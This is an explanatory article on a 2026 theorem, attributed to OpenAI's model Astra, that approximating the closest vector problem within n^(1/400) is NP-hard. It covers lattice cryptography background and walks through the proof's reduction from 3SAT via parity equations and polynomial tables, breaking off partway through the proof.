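# Astra's 2026 theorem on the closest vector problem and what it means for lattice-based cryptography

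## What is the closest vector problem, and what has it to do with encryption?

The closest vector problem is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a proof, by an internal version of the company's model Astra, that the problem is NP-hard even to approximate within a factor of n^(1/400). The newest encryption on the web relies on problems of the same family, but the theorem is a hardness result and provides no method of attack.

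### Lattices and nearest points

A vector here is a list of numbers, such as (3, 0), that marks a point in space, or the arrow from the origin to that point. A lattice is the endless regular pattern of points reached by adding and subtracting n vectors, each any number of times, where none of the vectors is a combination of the others. These n vectors are a basis of the lattice, and n is its dimension, which papers on the theorem also call the rank. *The Complexity of the Shortest Vector Problem* (Bennett, 2022) defines a lattice as the set of all sums a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ, where b₁ to bₙ are the basis vectors and a₁ to aₙ can be any whole numbers, including negative ones.

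The closest vector problem (CVP) is to find the lattice point at the smallest straight-line distance from a given target. In two dimensions, for example, the basis (3, 0) and (1, 2) generates a lattice made up of rows of points three units apart, with each row two units above the last and shifted one unit to the right. The lattice includes (0, 0), (3, 0), (1, 2) and (4, 2), but not (2, 0). If the target is (2.2, 0.9), which lies between lattice points, the closest lattice point is (3, 0), about 1.20 units away.

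An approximate version of the problem accepts more answers. Fix an approximation factor, usually written γ, and accept any lattice point that is at most γ times as far from the target as the best one. With a factor of 1.5, the limit in this example is 1.5 × 1.20, or about 1.81:

| Lattice point | Distance from (2.2, 0.9) | Ratio to the best | Acceptable for factor 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1.20 | 1.00 | yes |
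| (1, 2) | 1.63 | 1.35 | yes |
| (4, 2) | 2.11 | 1.75 | no |
| (0, 0) | 2.38 | 1.97 | no |

A larger factor makes the problem easier because more points count as answers. A proof that the problem stays hard is therefore stronger if it covers a larger factor. The factor may also grow with the dimension n, so it is often written as an expression in n.

The shortest vector problem (SVP) is to find the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice. Unlike CVP, it has no target. The zero vector is excluded because it belongs to every lattice and would always be the shortest. In the example, the shortest nonzero vectors are (1, 2) and its mirror image (−1, −2), both of length √5, or about 2.24. The basis vector (3, 0) is longer. SVP and CVP are similar, but hardness has been more difficult to prove for SVP. Peter van Emde Boas conjectured in 1981 that SVP with ordinary distances is NP-hard, and Wan (2026)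 proved it in *NP-hardness of SVP in Euclidean Space*.

Complexity theorists mostly work with a yes-or-no version of CVP called GapCVP. Besides the lattice and the target, the input includes a distance r. The answer is "yes" if the target lies within r of the lattice and "no" if it lies farther away than γ times r. The input comes with a promise that one of these two cases holds, so either answer is acceptable for a target in between. Suppose r is 1 and γ is 1.5 in the lattice above. The target (2.5, 0.5) is a "yes" because (3, 0) is only about 0.71 away. The target (1.5, 0.5) is a "no" because its three nearest lattice points are all about 1.58 away. The original target (2.2, 0.9) is 1.20 away from the lattice, which puts it in the gap that the promise excludes.

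### Why hundreds of dimensions are different

The example takes a minute with pencil and paper. One way to solve it is to write the target in terms of the basis, as 0.58 times (3, 0) plus 0.45 times (1, 2), and round both coefficients. They round to 1 and 0, which gives (3, 0), the closest lattice point.

That success depends on the basis. The vectors (4, 2) and (7, 2) generate the same lattice, since their difference is (3, 0) and subtracting (3, 0) from (4, 2) gives (1, 2). But they are longer and point in nearly the same direction. In this basis, the target is about 0.32 times (4, 2) plus 0.13 times (7, 2). Both coefficients round to 0, so rounding returns the origin, which is almost twice as far from the target as the closest lattice point. Rounding therefore fails even for factor 1.5.

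In the plane, we can fix this by trying a few neighbouring points. If each of the two multipliers can be −1, 0 or 1, there are nine points to check, and (3, 0) is among them. In n dimensions the same search covers 3ⁿ points, which for n = 500 is a number with 239 digits. With a bad enough basis, even this search can miss the closest point, because the right multipliers may be far from the rounded ones.

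Cleverer methods exist, but they are either slow or inaccurate. Gao's *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction* (2026), which explains Zhao Song's later strengthening of the theorem, reports that an algorithm by Daniele Micciancio and Panagiotis Voulgaris solves exact CVP in time that grows as 2 raised to a constant multiple of n. For SVP, the best practical methods that Bennett lists take about 2^(0.292n) steps on an ordinary computer, or roughly 2^146 at n = 500. Fast algorithms are less accurate. László Babai's nearest-plane method first improves the basis and then rounds one direction at a time. It runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, but it guarantees only an approximation factor of 2^(n/2). Somewhat better guarantees exist, but they are still nearly exponential. The lattice cryptographer Chris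 Peikert said in *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever about the result, that efficient algorithms achieve only enormous factors, while the factors that matter in cryptography are small powers of n, such as n or n².

### What "NP-hard" means

Decades of work have produced no fast algorithm for CVP. This suggests that none exists, but nobody can yet prove it outright. Complexity theory can, however, tie CVP's difficulty to that of thousands of other problems.

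The theory deals with yes-or-no problems. The class P contains those that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. The class NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if no one knows a fast way to find it. GapCVP is an example, because if the target lies within r of the lattice, the nearby lattice point is the certificate, and checking it takes a little arithmetic. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P, but no one has proved it.

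The standard example of a problem in NP is 3SAT. Its input is a logical formula over variables that can each be true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true at once. Gao's running example has five variables and three clauses:

- x₁ or not x₂ or x₃
- not x₁ or x₄ or x₅
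- x₂ or x₃ or not x₅

Setting x₁, x₃ and x₅ to true and the other two to false satisfies all three clauses, so the answer is "yes" and those five values are the certificate. Setting only x₂ and x₅ to true fails because it makes the first clause false. Five variables allow 32 combinations, few enough to try them all. With s variables there are 2^s combinations. Uwe Schöning's randomized search needs only about (4/3)^s tries, which is still exponential.

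A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them, and so prove P = NP. The Cook–Levin theorem shows that 3SAT is NP-hard. To show that another problem is NP-hard, it is then enough to give a reduction from 3SAT, which is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each 3SAT formula into an instance of that problem with the same answer.

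The direction of the conversion matters. If a procedure turns formulas into CVP instances, anyone with a fast CVP solver could decide a formula by converting it and running the solver on the result. CVP must therefore be at least as hard as 3SAT. A procedure that turned CVP instances into formulas would show only that CVP is no harder than 3SAT, which is not evidence that CVP is hard.

For approximate CVP, the reduction must also leave a gap between the two cases. It must send every satisfiable formula to a target within distance r of the lattice, and every unsatisfiable formula to a target more than γ times r away. Theorists call the first condition completeness and the second soundness. The reduction must meet both without determining whether the formula is satisfiable, because that would mean solving 3SAT. Peikert singled this out as the reason such proofs are intricate.

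Given such a reduction, an algorithm that approximates CVP within a factor of γ would decide 3SAT. For the lattice and target that the reduction produces, the algorithm returns some lattice point. If the formula is satisfiable, the closest lattice point is within r of the target, so the returned point is within γr. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every lattice point is farther than γr from the target. Comparing the returned point's distance with γr therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable. This is what it means for CVP to be NP-hard to approximate within a factor of γ.

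NP-hardness concerns algorithms that must succeed on every input. As Gao notes, an NP-hard problem can still be easy for particular instances and for whole special families of instances.

### Codes, the finite relatives of lattices

OpenAI's proof gets from formulas to lattices through error-correcting codes, so explaining it requires one more problem. A binary word is a string of zeros and ones. We add two words of the same length position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. A binary linear code is a set of words of one length that contains the sum of any two of its members. For example, the words 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011 form a binary linear code, since the sum of any two of them is also in the set.

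The Hamming distance between two words is the number of positions in which they differ. In the nearest codeword problem, we are given a code and a word, and must find the codeword at the smallest Hamming distance from that word. A receiver faces this problem when noise has flipped some bits of a message and it looks for the codeword that could have become the received word with the fewest flips. If 11110 arrives and the code is the one above, the nearest codeword is 11100, at distance 1. The codeword 11011 is at distance 2, 00111 at 3 and 00000 at 4. Approximation works as it does for lattices, so with a factor of 2, 11011 would also be an acceptable answer.

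A list of k words is enough to describe a code, because their sums produce all the others, but the code contains 2^k codewords, too many to search one by one, as with lattices. An equivalent form of the problem, syndrome decoding, describes the code by parity checks. Each check fixes whether the number of ones in certain positions is even or odd, and the task is to find the word with the fewest ones that meets all the checks. Finding some word that meets them is easy, because Gaussian elimination solves the checks as linear equations, but finding one with few ones is hard.

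### From noisy equations to encryption standards

Most lattice-based encryption is based on learning with errors (LWE), a problem that Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task is to find a list of secret numbers from linear equations with random coefficients. All arithmetic is done modulo a fixed number q, so only remainders after division by q count. If the equations were exact, elimination would recover the secret quickly, but in LWE each right-hand side has a small random error. With q = 17 and the secret (4, 9), the true equation 3x₁ + 5x₂ = 6 might be published as 3x₁ + 5x₂ = 7. Elimination then fails because combining equations also combines their errors, and no other efficient method is known. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) outlines how to encrypt a single bit this way. The sender transmits an approximately correct equation for a zero and a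 badly wrong one for a one, and plausibly only someone who knows the secret can tell them apart.

Solving many such equations becomes a CVP problem when their right-hand sides are written as one long vector. The vectors that error-free equations could produce, together with all vectors that differ from them by multiples of q, form a lattice. The errors move the published vector slightly off a lattice point. Finding the nearest lattice point removes the errors, leaving equations that elimination can solve.

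An LWE instance is nonetheless a special kind of CVP instance in two respects. First, its target is guaranteed to lie very near the lattice, whereas a general CVP target is not. Dadush, Regev and Stephens-Davidowitz (2014), in *On the Closest Vector Problem with a Distance Guarantee*, treat CVP with this guarantee as a separate problem, bounded distance decoding. If the target's distance from the lattice is less than half the length of the lattice's shortest nonzero vector, only one lattice point can be that close, because the difference between two such points would be a nonzero lattice vector shorter than the shortest one. In the plane example the limit is about 1.12, so the target at distance 1.20 is just outside it.

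The other difference is that an LWE instance is random. A cipher's keys are chosen at random, so it needs a problem that is hard on average. Safra (2022), in *Mathematics of computation through the lens of linear equations and lattices*, points out that NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. A proof that CVP has hard instances therefore does not by itself show that a cipher is secure.

Two United States federal standards, both effective since August 2024, are based on structured variants of these problems. ML-KEM, which NIST, the country's standards institute, derived from CRYSTALS-Kyber, is for key exchange. One party publishes a key, the other uses it to produce a shared secret and a ciphertext, and the first party recovers the same secret from the ciphertext. Both can then encrypt their traffic with that secret. ML-KEM relies on module LWE with q = 3329. The secret numbers come in blocks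 of 256, and the scheme treats each block as a polynomial. The three versions, ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024, use two, three and four blocks. The other standard, ML-DSA, is derived from CRYSTALS-Dilithium and is for digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it (Federal Register, 2024).

NIST adopted both because it believes they would withstand a large quantum computer, which would break the older public-key methods. An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists, so browsers and websites have moved early. Over half of the human-initiated traffic through the network company Cloudflare already has post-quantum encryption, according to Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it*. Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* tracks the spread among web servers of X25519MLKEM768,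 a key exchange that combines ML-KEM-768 with an older method based on elliptic curves.

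## What exactly does the paper prove, and what was known before?

The main theorem in Chapter 7 of the paper that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026 is that GapCVP in the Euclidean norm, with approximation factor n^(1/400), is NP-hard under deterministic polynomial-time many-one reductions from 3SAT. Before that, the largest factor for which anyone had proved CVP NP-hard dated from 2003 and was n raised to an exponent that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

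### The theorem, term by term

With this factor, GapCVP is the problem of distinguishing a target within distance r of the lattice from one more than n^(1/400) · r away. Here n is the dimension of the lattice, which is very different from the length of the formula that the reduction starts from. The factor n^(1/400) is the 400th root of n, which is close to 1 for any ordinary n but grows without limit as n increases.

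"Euclidean" refers to ordinary straight-line distance, which is the p = 2 case of a family of distances called ℓₚ norms. The ℓₚ norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, each raised to the power p. The vector (3, 4), for example, has norm 7 when p = 1 and 5 when p = 2. *Fine-grained hardness of CVP(P)* (2019) describes the Euclidean norm as the most important and best-studied one for lattices.

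"Many-one" is the formal name for the kind of reduction introduced in the previous section, which produces one instance for each formula. "Deterministic" means that the reduction makes no random choices. Some well-known hardness proofs for SVP need randomness, including one by Subhash Khot that Hair and Sahai (2026) recall in *Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP in Every ℓₚ Norm with p>2*. Khot's proof shows that a fast algorithm for SVP within any constant factor would place NP inside RP, a class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time. A deterministic reduction gives the stronger conclusion that a polynomial-time algorithm for the gap problem would imply P = NP.

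The reduction is polynomial-time because the exponent is the same for all formulas, but the exponent is so large that nobody will ever run the reduction. According to OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, a companion text that an AI model wrote from the original chains of thought, a formula of size N becomes a lattice of dimension at most 40N^401, and writing down its basis takes on the order of N^802 bits. For N = 10, the limit is 4 × 10^402 dimensions.

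The exponent 1/400 is small because the lattice is so large, but the gap it gives is wide. At the upper limit of 40N^401 dimensions, n^(1/400) is slightly more than N, so the reduction separates satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas by a factor of roughly the formula's size.

The theorem does not depend on any unproved hypothesis, including any about how fast 3SAT can be solved. *Deterministic Parameterized Inapproximability of the Shortest Vector and Minimum Distance Problems* (2026) cites preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic that give deterministic subexponential-time algorithms for 3SAT. These algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time, so they do not imply P = NP, and the meaning of NP-hardness is unchanged. They do undermine lower bounds on running time that assume 3SAT takes exponential time, including some in recent work on constant-factor CVP.

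### The companion results

The same construction gives three more hardness results. Weisstein's *Closest Vector Problem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, lists them alongside the main one. For binary codes, the nearest codeword problem and syndrome decoding are both NP-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/200), where n is the word length. For lattices, CVP in the ℓₚ norm is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/(200p)) for every fixed rational p ≥ 1. The exponent is 1/200 for p = 1, 1/400 for the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and 1/800 for p = 4.

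The exponents follow this pattern because the proof establishes the gap for codes and then transfers it to lattices with the same n. A codeword that differs from the received word in w positions corresponds to a lattice point that is off by 1 in each of w coordinates. Its Euclidean distance is √w, so a hundredfold gap in the number of differences becomes a tenfold gap in distance. In the ℓₚ norm the distance is the p-th root of w, so the gap shrinks more as p grows. In the limiting case p = ∞, distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate, so every such point is at distance 1 and the gap vanishes. This is why the companion result covers only finite p.

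### From exact answers to almost-polynomial factors

The earliest results concerned exact solutions. Elwyn Berlekamp, Robert McEliece and Henk van Tilborg showed in 1978 that syndrome decoding is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. Van Emde Boas proved in 1981 that exact CVP is NP-hard. Neither theorem rules out a fast algorithm that always finds a lattice point at most 1% farther away than the closest one.

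In 1997, Sanjeev Arora, László Babai, Jacques Stern and Z. Sweedyk proved that CVP is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, however large. They also proved similar results for codes and for systems of linear equations.

Irit Dinur, Guy Kindler and Shmuel Safra next proved hardness for a factor that grows with the dimension, reaching an almost-polynomial factor in 1998. The journal version, *Approximating CVP to within almost-polynomial factors is NP-hard* (Dinur, Kindler and colleagues, 2003), added Ran Raz as a fourth author and refined the factor to n^(c/log log n) for some constant c > 0. This remained the best unconditional result for Euclidean CVP for 23 years.

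The 2003 factor, n^(c/log log n), is "almost polynomial" in the sense that its exponent falls toward zero as n grows. Suppose c is 1 and logarithms are to base 2. At n = 2^16, or 65,536, log log n is 4, so the exponent is 1/4 and the factor is 16. At n = 2^256, the exponent is only 1/8, but the factor is 2^32, about 4.3 billion. The factor eventually outgrows every fixed power of log n, but it eventually falls below n^δ for every fixed δ above zero, because the exponent is less than δ once log log n exceeds c/δ. The 2003 theorem therefore does not give hardness within n^δ for any such δ.

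### The PCP theorem

A hardness proof for approximation has to handle formulas that are barely unsatisfiable. An unsatisfiable formula with a million clauses may still have an assignment that makes 999,999 of them true. A straightforward translation into geometry would then leave some lattice point almost as close to the target as if the formula were satisfiable, and the gap between the two cases would be negligible.

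The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, gets around this. It provides a polynomial-time procedure that rewrites formulas so that satisfiable ones stay satisfiable, while in unsatisfiable ones every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proofs", after an equivalent version of the theorem in which a proof of satisfiability can be written so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols has a good chance of catching a false one. Safra gives a consequence for linear equations. Elimination works only if some solution satisfies all of them. If the best one satisfies only almost all, a fast method for finding such a solution would imply P = NP.

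The 1997 hardness results for constant factors build on the PCP theorem, and those for almost-polynomial factors use the same body of techniques. In 2025, Vijay Bhattiprolu, Venkatesan Guruswami and Xuandi Ren used deterministic reductions that avoid the PCP theorem to show that the nearest codeword problem, the analogue for codes, is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. According to OpenAI's account of the history, their almost-polynomial factors require a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that some NP problems have no quasipolynomial-time algorithms (ones slightly slower than polynomial). The direct reduction of August 2026 also avoids the PCP theorem, and it proves hardness for a factor that is a fixed power of n.

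### The Projection Games Conjecture

Before August 2026, theorists could show that the closest vector problem is hard to approximate within a fixed power of n only by assuming a conjectured strengthening of the PCP theorem. The conjecture concerns projection games, in which the task is to label the points of a network so that as many connections as possible are consistent.

Any 3SAT formula gives an example, with one point for each clause, one point for each variable, and a connection between each clause and each of its three variables. A variable's label is true or false. A clause's label is one of the seven ways of setting its three variables that make the clause true. A connection is satisfied if the clause's label gives the variable the same value as the variable's own label. The three-clause formula from the previous section has nine connections, and the satisfying assignment given there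 satisfies them all.

The value of a game is the largest fraction of connections that any labelling can satisfy. Satisfiable formulas give games of value 1. For the million-clause formula with one violated clause, the value is still almost 1, because a labelling can satisfy 2,999,999 of the 3,000,000 connections by giving the violated clause a label that differs from the assignment in one variable. The PCP theorem gives better games, in which unsatisfiable formulas have a value of at most ε for some small constant ε. *Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover* (2026) uses a recent and efficient version, in which the number of labels is constant and the game is larger than the formula only by a factor of a fixed power of the logarithm of the formula's size.

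Dana Moshkovitz's Projection Games Conjecture is that ε can shrink as the game grows. In *Projection Games Conjecture*, Weisstein states it for every ε down to N^(−c), where N is the size of the game and c is some positive constant. For each such ε, a polynomial-time reduction would turn satisfiable formulas into games of value 1 and unsatisfiable formulas into games of value at most ε. The number of labels may grow only as a fixed power of 1/ε, and N may be only slightly more than the formula's size times a fixed power of 1/ε. If c were 1/2, for instance, a game of size one million could have an ε as small as one in a thousand.

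To produce a gap that is a power of n, a reduction to lattices must start from a game whose gap is a power of the game's size. Moshkovitz in 2015 and Priyanka Mukhopadhyay in 2022 both used this approach to prove hardness of lattice problems within a fixed power of n, assuming the conjecture is true. Sahai and Hair (2025) proved almost-polynomial hardness for SVP in ℓₚ norms with p above 2, but for a polynomial factor they had to assume the Sliding Scale Conjecture, a closely related conjecture that also involves errors shrinking as a power of the input size. In August 2026 they obtained a polynomial factor without that assumption.

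The Projection Games Conjecture still appears to be open. *Polynomial Swap Coboundary Expansion with Applications to LTCs and PCPs* (2026), from November, gives a PCP construction that works for each fixed ε, but the conjecture requires ε to shrink as the input grows. The construction's bound on the number of symbols also grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε, while the conjecture requires polynomial growth. OpenAI's models did prove the better-known Unique Games Conjecture, but there the error stays fixed as the input grows. The Projection Games Conjecture is not among the headings of *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of OpenAI's results as of 7 October. The question now matters less for CVP, because the new theorem holds even if the conjecture is false.

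### How large is n^(1/400)?

For any lattice that fits into a computer, n^(1/400) is barely above 1. At n = 1,000 it is about 1.017, so an acceptable answer can be at most about 1.7% farther from the target than the closest lattice point. The factor reaches 2 only at n = 2^400, a number with 121 digits.

The table compares it with the factor for codes and the 2003 factor. Dinur and colleagues proved only that some positive c works, so the last two columns use assumed values of c. Logarithms are again to base 2.

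| n | New factor for CVP, n^(1/400) | New factor for codes, n^(1/200) | 2003 factor if c = 1 | 2003 factor if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.017 | 1.035 | 8.0 | 1.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.035 | 1.072 | 24.5 | 1.033 |
| 2^400 | 2 | 4 | 8.5 × 10^13 | 1.38 |
| 10^400 | 10 | 100 | 3.6 × 10^38 | 2.43 |

The new theorem can look weaker than earlier results because its factor, n^(1/400), stays below 2 until the dimension n reaches 2^400, and the 1997 result already covers a factor of 2. The new factor would exceed the 2003 factor only beyond n = 2^(2^400), where log log n reaches 400, if c were 1, but beyond n = 65,536 if c were 0.01.

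NP-hardness is about how difficulty grows over all dimensions, and none of these theorems, old or new, applies to one particular n. Complexity theorists therefore compare factors by their growth, and a fixed power of n grows faster than n^(c/log log n) for every constant c. If someone had found a polynomial-time algorithm for CVP with a guaranteed factor of n^(1/1000) in July 2026, no unconditional theorem would have turned it into a proof of P = NP, because that factor eventually exceeds those then known to be NP-hard. Since August, the same algorithm would prove P = NP, because its factor is smaller than the new theorem's n^(1/400).

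Gradually enlarging the older gaps could not reach a fixed power of the dimension either. The standard way to enlarge a gap is to take the product of an instance with itself, but according to OpenAI's companion text, this multiplies the dimensions as well as the gaps. With k copies, a gap of 2 in dimension m becomes a gap of 2^k in dimension m^k. As a power of the new dimension, the gap still has exponent 1/log m, which goes to zero as m grows. Raising the gap to m would take log m copies and a lattice of dimension m^(log m), which is too large to write down in polynomial time.

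A fixed exponent also allows a direct comparison between the proven hardness and its known limit, which lies near the square root of n, where NP-hardness would have consequences that most theorists consider implausible. Before August 2026 the best proven exponent was in effect zero. Afterwards the open question was how far hardness extends between 1/400 and 1/2. Within weeks Song (2026), in *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^(1/2−ε)*, proved hardness for every exponent below 1/2.

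## How does the published proof work?

The proof converts a 3SAT formula into a system of equations over zeros and ones, the equations into a nearest codeword problem, and the code into a lattice with a target point. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Peikert said that the step from codes to lattices is simple and was already known. The new part is the conversion from the formula to the code, and most of that work goes into the equations.

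### Why the equations need a gap

Each equation specifies whether the sum of certain unknown bits is even or odd. The hard part is finding a solution with few ones. The reduction also produces a number R. If the formula is satisfiable, the equations must have a solution with R ones. If it is unsatisfiable, every solution must have more than 4 · M^(1/200) · R ones, where M is the number of unknown bits. The later steps carry this gap over to codes and lattices.

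A naive encoding can accept an assignment that violates a clause. It gives each clause one unknown bit for each way of satisfying it, and computes the variables from these bits by parity. For example, the clause "x₁ or x₂" has three satisfying assignments, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), where 1 means true and 0 means false. The intended solution sets the bit for exactly one of them to 1. But a parity equation can only require an odd number of ones, so a solution may also set all three bits to 1. Two of the three assignments make x₁ true and two make x₂ true, and two counts as zero in parity arithmetic, so the three add up to (0,0), the one assignment that violates the clause.

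The trick adds two extra ones to the solution. For the earlier million-clause formula with one violated clause, the naive encoding has a solution with 1,000,002 ones, compared with 1,000,000 for a satisfiable formula, so the gap is negligible. OpenAI's companion text describes this kind of cancellation as the common obstacle for the approaches that failed.

### An assignment as a polynomial

The published encoding spreads each assignment over a very large table, so that a small difference between two assignments shows up in almost every entry. It does this with polynomials over a finite field of characteristic two. Such a field is a finite set of numbers that we can add, subtract, multiply and divide, with 1 + 1 = 0, so adding and subtracting are the same operation.

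The smallest field of this kind is {0, 1}. The next has four elements, 0, 1, ω and ω + 1, where ω² = ω + 1. Then ω · (ω + 1) = ω² + ω = 1, so 1/ω = ω + 1.

Each of the formula's m variables gets its own field element, its anchor. For every truth assignment there is exactly one polynomial Q, of degree less than m, that takes the assigned bit at each anchor, just as exactly one straight line passes through two given points. Suppose there are two variables, with anchors 0 and 1. For the assignment (1,0), Q must be 1 at 0 and 0 at 1, which gives Q(X) = 1 + X. The reduction then records the values of Q at the remaining field elements, here ω and ω + 1:

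| Assignment | Q(X) | Q(ω) | Q(ω + 1) | (Q(X) − 1)/X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/X |
| (0,1) | X | ω | ω + 1 | (1 + X)/X |
| (1,0) | 1 + X | ω + 1 | ω | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two different polynomials of degree less than m agree at fewer than m points. With 100 variables and a field of about a million elements, the polynomials of two assignments agree at 99 points at most, even if the assignments differ in only one bit. Reed–Solomon codes, which consist of the value lists of low-degree polynomials, correct errors for the same reason.

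The last column of the table shows how to test one bit without evaluating Q at the anchor. The quotient (Q(X) − β)/(X − a) is a polynomial exactly when Q takes the value β at the anchor a. For the assignment (1,0), the first variable has anchor 0 and bit 1, and (Q(X) − 1)/X = X/X = 1. The wrong bit, 0, gives (1 + X)/X, which is not a polynomial because it has no value at X = 0. In the table, (Q(X) − 1)/X is a polynomial exactly when the first bit is 1.

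### The tables and their equations

The unknown bits fill a set of tables. Each table has a row for every field element that is not an anchor, and a column for every field element. A one in row p and column w records the value w at the point p. The global table is meant to hold the values of Q. For the assignment (1,0) over the four-element field it looks like this:

| Point | 0 | 1 | ω | ω + 1 |
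|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ω + 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each way of satisfying a clause also has its own table. The clause "x₁ or x₂" can be satisfied in three ways. A clause with three variables can be satisfied in seven, so the three-clause formula from the start of this account needs 21 clause tables in addition to the global one.

Given a satisfying assignment, the intended solution fills in the global table. For each clause, it also copies the global table into the one clause table that matches the assignment and leaves the clause's other tables at zero. With one clause and two points, four of the 32 unknown bits are ones. In general, the solution has R ones, where R is the number of points times (the number of clauses + 1).

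*Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within n^(1/8−ε)* (2026), a preprint that builds on the OpenAI proof, writes out the equations in four families:

- Every row of the global table has an odd number of ones.
- For each clause, the clause's tables add up to the global table, position by position, in parity arithmetic.
- In every table, the power sums of the rows are values of low-degree polynomials.
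- In every clause table, the same holds for the shifted power sums, which test the bits.

The second family already blocks the trick from the naive encoding. The three ways of satisfying "x₁ or x₂" correspond to the polynomials 1 + X, X and 1. Their values at the point ω are ω + 1, ω and 1, and each value has its own column. Ones cancel only within a column, so the ones in these three columns cannot add up to a single one in column 0, the column for the violating assignment (0,0).

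The power sums need more explanation. The j-th power sum of a row is the sum of the j-th powers of all values that the row records. A row with ones in columns 1 and ω, for example, has these power sums:

- for j = 0, 1 + 1 = 0
- for j = 1, 1 + ω
- for j = 2, 1 + ω² = ω
- for j = 3, 1 + ω³ = 0, because ω³ = 1

In each table, the j-th power sum of row p must equal a polynomial in p of degree at most m · j. The intended solution satisfies this condition automatically. In a filled table, row p records the single value Q(p), where Q is a polynomial of degree less than m, so the row's j-th power sum is Q(p)^j, which has degree at most m · j. In a table of zeros, every power sum is zero, which also satisfies the condition.

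The shifted power sums replace the value w with (w − β)/(p − a), where a is the anchor of a variable in the clause and β is that variable's bit in the table's way of satisfying the clause. Each variable in the clause has its own set of these sums, with degree limit (m − 1) · j. The denominator is never zero because the anchors have no rows. In the intended solution, the clause table has the right bits, so the quotient (Q(X) − β)/(X − a) and its powers are polynomials. A satisfying assignment therefore gives a solution of all the equations with exactly R ones, which proves the satisfiable case.

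These conditions involve high powers, but they are linear in the unknown bits because the columns are fixed in advance, which makes each w^j a known constant. For example, the first power sum of a row with bits x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the columns 0, 1, ω and ω + 1 is x₁ + ω · x₂ + (ω + 1) · x₃. The condition that a list of values comes from a low-degree polynomial is also linear. Over ordinary numbers, the values v₁, v₂ and v₃ at the points 1, 2 and 3 lie on a straight line exactly when v₁ − 2v₂ + v₃ = 0, and similar equations exist for higher degrees and other fields. Each element of the four-element field has the form a + bω with bits a and b, so one equation over that field is the same as two parity equations. Larger fields work the same way with more bits.

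The four-element field is too small for the tests to work. The wrong quotient (1 + X)/X equals X at both ω and ω + 1, so the two available rows cannot distinguish it from the polynomial X. A field of eight elements leaves six rows, and there the test succeeds. If (1 + X)/X agreed with some polynomial f(X) of degree at most 1 at three points, then 1 + X and X · f(X) would agree there too. Both have degree at most 2, so they would have to be the same polynomial. But at X = 0, 1 + X is 1 and X · f(X) is 0. The real reduction uses an enormous field, which leaves enough rows for power sums of much higher degree.

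### From a light solution back to an assignment

Most of the proof deals with the unsatisfiable case. It shows that any solution with at most 4 · M^(1/200) · R ones yields a satisfying assignment, so an unsatisfiable formula has no such solution. Gao describes the corresponding step in Song's later reduction as the difficult converse, where nonlinear quantities become separate unknowns in a linear system and the proof must show that a solution with few ones still comes from a real assignment.

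The proof needs the limit on the number of ones. Over the four-element field, a row with ones in all four columns has power sums of zero for j = 0, 1 and 2, just as an empty row does. In a field with q elements, a full row has the same power sums as an empty one up to j = q − 2. With enough ones, a solution can therefore satisfy the equations in rows that encode nothing.

#### Most rows record few values

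If the whole solution has few ones, only a small share of the rows in any table can have many ones. The proof discards rows with more ones than a set cutoff. It does this separately for each table, because a row with too many ones in one table may be usable in another. According to OpenAI's companion text, requiring one common set of good rows would multiply the loss by the number of clauses.

#### The power sums determine the values

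In the remaining rows, the values can be worked out from the power sums. Take a row that records two values, and suppose we know only its first four power sums: 0, ω + 1, ω and 0. The two values are the roots of some equation Y² + c₁Y + c₀ = 0, and the power sums must obey the same relation:

- c₀ · 0 + c₁ · (ω + 1) = ω
- c₀ · (ω + 1) + c₁ · ω = 0

Solving these gives c₁ = ω + 1 and c₀ = ω. The equation Y² + (ω + 1)Y + ω = 0 has roots 1 and ω, which are the columns in the example above.

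The method also detects how many values a row records. If a row records two different values u and v, its first three power sums s₀, s₁ and s₂ satisfy s₀s₂ − s₁² = (u − v)², which is not zero. If the row records one value or none, s₀s₂ − s₁² is zero. For larger numbers of values, the same test uses a larger determinant, called a Hankel determinant.

#### The rows fit together

The power sums and the determinant both follow low-degree polynomials from row to row. A nonzero polynomial of low degree has few zeros, so if h is the largest number of values in any good row of a table, nearly all good rows of that table must have exactly h values.

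The proof can therefore solve for the equation once, using X instead of a particular point, so the coefficients are fractions of polynomials in X. For example, if a clause table records the values of both X and 1 + X in every row, the power sums lead to Y² + Y + X² + X = 0. The roots, X and 1 + X, are two functions that describe the table's ones across all the rows.

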